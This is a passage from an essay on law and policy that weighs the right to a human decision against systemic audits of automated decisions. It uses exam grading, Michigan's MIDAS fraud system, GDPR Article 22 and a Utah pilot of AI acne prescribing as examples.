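Huq develops his alternative in *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay for the magazine Psyche. He distinguishes two complaints a person might bring to a human: that the machine got her own case wrong, and that the machine is too defective for anyone to use in its present state. He would base a right of appeal on the second complaint and have auditors or an ombudsman enforce it, rather than leave it to individual lawsuits. In his article he had called the right "justiciable", meaning a court could enforce it, so the essay seems to give individuals less.

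His first example is school grading. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate canceled final exams for 175,000 students because of the pandemic and estimated their grades from coursework, earlier exam results and data about each school. Thousands of people signed a petition complaining about low grades, but students could not appeal the predictive part of the grading. In the UK, a similar method for A-levels, the exams that decide university entrance, led to accusations of racial bias.

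Huq thinks individual appeals would have made such grades less fair, because wealthier families would have appealed more often. Students at wealthy schools who received inflated grades would also have kept them, since they would have had no reason to appeal.

Suppose the software wrongly lowers the grades of 100 students at poor schools and 20 at wealthy ones. If a fifth of those at the poor schools and three-fifths of those at the wealthy schools appeal successfully, appeals correct 20 grades at poor schools and 12 at wealthy ones. More students benefit at the poor schools, yet those schools' share of the errors rises from 83 to 91 per cent. Huq is therefore right that appeals can concentrate errors on disadvantaged people, but those people would not necessarily be better off without appeals. They might be if students whose grades were corrected took university places that disadvantaged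 students would otherwise have won.

In England, protests led the government to abandon the A-level grades within days and let students have their teachers' estimates if those were higher. This helped people who would never have appealed, as Huq would want, but it did so by restoring human judgement. Teachers had been generous, and about 38 per cent of entries received one of the top two grades, up from about 25 per cent the year before.

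Huq's other example is Michigan's MIDAS. According to Psyche, roughly 85 per cent of the 40,195 claims that MIDAS tagged as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015 were not fraudulent, a little below the audit figure of 93 per cent. State law imposed heavy penalties for fraud, and the agency's revenues rose from $3 million to $69 million. Officials who worked with the system had an error rate of 44 per cent, which Huq calls not much better than flipping a coin. He thinks the real question is whether any affordable system could catch fraud without accusing so many innocent people.

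But if the agency had flipped a coin for each of the 40,195 flagged claims, it would have decided about 20,000 of them wrongly instead of 34,000. While a system as bad as MIDAS is running, almost any review helps, and the people accused cannot wait for a better one. Huq can answer that a competent audit would have stopped MIDAS within weeks.

The difficulty is getting someone to carry out that audit. Huq distrusts individual complaints because complainants have biased incentives, but an agency that collects millions from false accusations has worse incentives. His proposal therefore needs auditors whom the agency neither chooses nor pays, and who can switch the system off.

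### Better decisions by any means

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reads Huq as arguing for a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. In The Regulatory Review, he says agencies should compare their software with the officials it would replace, test it before use and audit it repeatedly afterwards. He makes an exception for cases that no data cover and for fundamental choices of value, where people may still do better.

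On this view, people might one day be entitled to a machine decision. Coglianese expects that they may come to demand one, and gives the example of the online marketplace eBay, which offers customers a fully automated way to settle disputes. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than those who have never had a dispute. This is good evidence that people can be content with automated decisions in disputes over small purchases, but only slight evidence about how they would feel in disability benefit cases.

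A right to the better method must also specify the group over which the methods are compared, and neither Huq nor Coglianese does this. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 8 per cent of eligible claimants, at the same rate for every group. Software wrongly refuses only 5 per cent overall, but 30 per cent of the one in ten whose earnings are irregular. The software is better on average but much worse for people with irregular earnings. The agency could send those people to an official, but each group will contain smaller groups for whom the better method differs again.

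The right has to be a right to a good method, because nobody knows in advance which method would treat a particular person's case correctly. A person can therefore receive the wrong answer even when her right is fully respected.

### People before, after and above the loop

In European law, the strongest criticism of the existing right comes from people who want more human involvement. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) considers several aims of Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to foster human agency by involving people "before, after, and above the loop" instead of guaranteeing a human inside it.

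The phrase suggests dividing human involvement into stages. Before a welfare agency automates anything, officials and claimants might decide whether it should and which facts may count. Above the loop, supervisors might watch the system's error rates and stop it when they rise. After the loop, the claimant might contest the decision. When a data feed counted a woman's wages twice and her benefit stopped, supervisors could have caught the fault before it reached her, and someone reviewing the decision afterward could have restored her payments.

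Human involvement after the loop may restore much of what the proposal seems to discard. If a claimant can contest a decision before a person with the power to change it, she has a right to a human decision in the form of a right to contest. Adams-Prassl can consistently accept this, because his target is a generalised right to a human in the loop. His proposal is therefore a much better objection to requiring an official to take part in every decision than to the claim that one should be available when something goes wrong.

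Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, would keep the human in the loop but change who the organisation owes this to. They call Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right" and note that other lawyers compare its exceptions to the holes in Swiss cheese. Claimants cannot tell whether the right works, because no rule entitles them to know who looked at their case or what that person did.

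They would treat human intervention mainly as part of the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies with the law. The main instrument would be the data protection impact assessment, a written risk analysis that an organisation must complete before processing data in ways likely to put people at high risk. A bank would have to explain in advance what its reviewers were for and keep checking whether they achieved it. If the records showed that reviewers confirmed errors planted to test them as readily as correct refusals, the bank could no longer claim that its reviewers protected anyone.

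This is a sensible response to rubber-stamping, which an applicant can hardly detect from a single letter. Regulators can also act without waiting for a complaint. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms that managed its riders, partly because the company lacked the safeguards that Article 22 requires. That fine, like the later SCHUFA judgment, suggests that "unenforceable" is too strong.

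However, an impact assessment mostly involves the organisation and its regulator. The GDPR does not oblige a bank to publish the assessment, and a refused applicant cannot use it to reopen her case. Lazcoz and de Hert say that human intervention is no panacea and depends on the rest of the regulation to work. The same is true of impact assessments, which an organisation can fill in mechanically.

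### Utah's prescribing pilot

An experiment in Utah shows what happens to individual patients as system-level oversight replaces human review. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes creams for mild to moderate acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the software chooses from a set of preapproved treatments.

Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. Reports differ on the details. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes two physicians for each of the first 100 cases and a final sample of 10 per cent a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued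 Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician and a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that full review covers about 500 patients after the first 100, so sampling would start at around patient 601.

The first stage protects the patient because a physician can stop a bad prescription before she uses it. In the second stage, a physician can only cut the harm short. If reviews are weekly, the patient may apply the wrong cream for seven days. In the third stage, the company and the state use the checks mainly to learn how well the software is doing, and any benefit goes to later patients.

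Suppose the software goes on to treat 5,000 people, and physicians would disagree with 4 per cent of its prescriptions, or 200. This rate is realistic, because the company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent in earlier cases. A 10 per cent sample would include about 20 of the doubtful prescriptions and would be large enough to estimate the rate of disagreement to within two percentage points. The other 180 patients would not hear from a physician as a result of the sampling.

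Patient 501 still has a good deal of protection. She can message a physician through the app at no extra cost, and ABC News reports that a physician will look at every case involving a side effect. According to KSL, patients have weekly check-ins and move to a clinician if they are not improving. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. Patients who suffer physical harm keep their legal remedies, except where the agreement waives or modifies the law.

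She has lost the assurance that someone will look at her case without being asked. This matters for mistakes she cannot notice. She will report a burning rash, but she may not realise that her skin is improving more slowly than it would have on another cream. The loss is smaller where the physician would have missed the mistake too. If she misread a question about pregnancy, a physician reviewing the same answers and photographs would probably have approved the same prescription.

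This loss seems acceptable for mild acne, especially for someone who could not otherwise see a dermatologist. It would be harder to accept for a disease that does damage before the patient feels ill. The cases differ in how much harm an undetected error does and in whether the patient can detect it. Neither has much to do with whether she has a general right to a physician's judgement.

The pilot's tests for moving to the next stage are less strict than they look. The company must show 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and obtain the state's written approval. But physicians who see the software's choice first may defer to it, so it would be better if some of them prescribed without seeing it. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6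 per cent.

Physicians have objected to another company's pilot in the state, in which AI renews existing prescriptions. In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal calls for a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust doses and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Physicians have a professional interest in requiring a physician's involvement, but the objection is about safety, so a trial could test it. The board also complained that the state had not consulted it. KSL reports that the state included board members in developing the plan for the acne pilot.

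The state may also lack the authority to run such an experiment alone. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the software is a medical device that needs federal approval.

### Narrower rights

Legislators could limit the right to a human decision by stakes or by domain, grant it only on request, or have the automated system send certain cases to a person. The table applies these options to three people: the woman whose benefit stopped because of duplicated wages, patient 501, whose cream works poorly, and a driver whose account a ride-hailing platform has closed.

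| Limited right | Woman whose benefit stopped | Patient 501 | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes only | Yes, if losing an income counts | No | Yes, if losing a job counts |
| Platform work only | No | No | Yes |
| On request | If she asks | If she suspects a problem | If he asks |
| When the system is uncertain | Probably not, since her record looks normal | Only if the software has doubts | Only if the software has doubts |

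Limiting the right to high-stakes decisions is the most popular approach and the one with the weakest connection to accuracy. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that legislators insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. Let *L* be the harm that one error does, *e*ₘ the machine's error rate and *e*ₕ the rate with a human involved. The expected benefit of involving the human, per decision, is

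*L* × (*e*ₘ − *e*ₕ).

Higher stakes increase *L*, which strengthens the case for whichever makes fewer errors, the human or the machine. High stakes by themselves favour involving a human only if the reason for doing so does not depend on errors, as with Susienka's, or if a person may know something the machine does not.

A right for a particular domain is easier to apply, because people can tell in advance whether it covers them. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who works through a digital platform. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. In a note for a seminar at New York University, Adams-Prassl says the directive enacted several elements of his Oxford team's blueprint, though he wonders whether the right to a human decision should exist at all.

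The directive lets workers ask for an explanation and a review, and it requires platforms to regularly evaluate how their systems affect people. This is practical in a narrow field because legislators know what kind of harm to expect and roughly how many accounts platforms close. But the lines between domains can be arbitrary. A driver whose platform closes his account gets a human decision, while a shopkeeper whose bank closes hers by the same method may have to rely on Article 22.

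A right to a human decision can also apply only when someone asks for it. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate", according to The Regulatory Review. Some people will not want to opt out. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. But patient 501 may not ask for a human even if she would benefit from one, because she has no reason to suspect a problem.

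The system itself can also send cases to a person, for example when it detects a danger listed in advance. In another Utah pilot, for renewing prescriptions, signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy trigger an immediate review by a licensed clinician, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. This protects patients who would never think to ask for a review, but only against the listed dangers.

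The software could also abstain when it is uncertain, which is one of the safeguards Ferrara recommends. Suppose a system handles 10,000 claims and passes the 800 it is least sure about to officials. If it would have got a quarter of those wrong and 2 per cent of the rest, officials see 200 of its 384 potential errors while reading only 8 per cent of the files. They also see a much better mixture of cases than an appeals office where most appellants do not qualify.

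The software is wrong about the remaining 184 people, but with high confidence. It can recognise an unusual case, such as a claimant who resembles only eleven people in its records, but it can't tell that an ordinary-looking file is false. For example, a record that counts a month's wages twice looks like the record of somebody who earned more. An agency therefore has good reason to involve a human before a decision when the software is uncertain, but little reason to turn away a later complaint because the software was confident. Human review before a decision and review after a complaint catch different errors, and an agency could afford both if it kept the number of cases small.

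### When a sound system makes a mistake

Improving the system does not help everyone it gets wrong. Suppose a welfare agency has repaired its data feed, passed every audit, and reduced wrongful denials to one eligible claimant in a hundred, a lower rate than human officials could achieve. It then denies a woman's claim because it has credited her with the income of someone who shares her name. On Huq's account she has received a well-calibrated decision, so the right he proposes gives her no grounds for complaint. This is the critics' main reply to all the systemic alternatives. Her complaint is about the false answer in her own case rather than the system as a whole, and she needs someone who can find out what happened and correct it.

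She may struggle to get that far if the system is opaque. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* points out that poor records also make it hard for auditors to find errors and check compliance. Opponents of the right therefore have as much reason as its defenders to insist that agencies record the facts behind each decision. If this agency showed the woman the income it had attributed to her, she would recognise the mistake at once.

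The usual objection to letting a wrongly refused claimant appeal is that everyone else who was refused could appeal too, and reviewers may then add more errors than they remove. An agency could reduce this risk by giving each refused claimant the record and requiring any appeal to identify a particular mistake or omission. In the earlier worked example, 160 eligible and 570 ineligible people appealed, and an official who reversed 80 per cent of wrongful denials and 30 per cent of rightful ones added a net 43 errors. If the new requirement left 120 eligible and 150 ineligible appellants, the same official would correct 96 errors and make 45, reducing the total by 51.

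The requirement would also discourage 40 eligible people from appealing, probably including some who cannot read an official record or obtain a payslip. Free help would enable some of them to appeal. The result is a limited right for anyone who can point to a specific error or omission by the system. The case for this right does not depend on human decisions being better in general, and an agency could drop or tighten it if it found from its own figures that reviewers were doing harm.

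Huq may already have conceded something close to this. He wants an ombudsman to enforce the right to a well-calibrated decision, and ombudsmen spend much of their time investigating complaints from individuals. Many ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy, so the agency could ignore it and leave the woman without her benefit. If the legislature gave the ombudsman power to correct the decision, a human could review her case and change the outcome.
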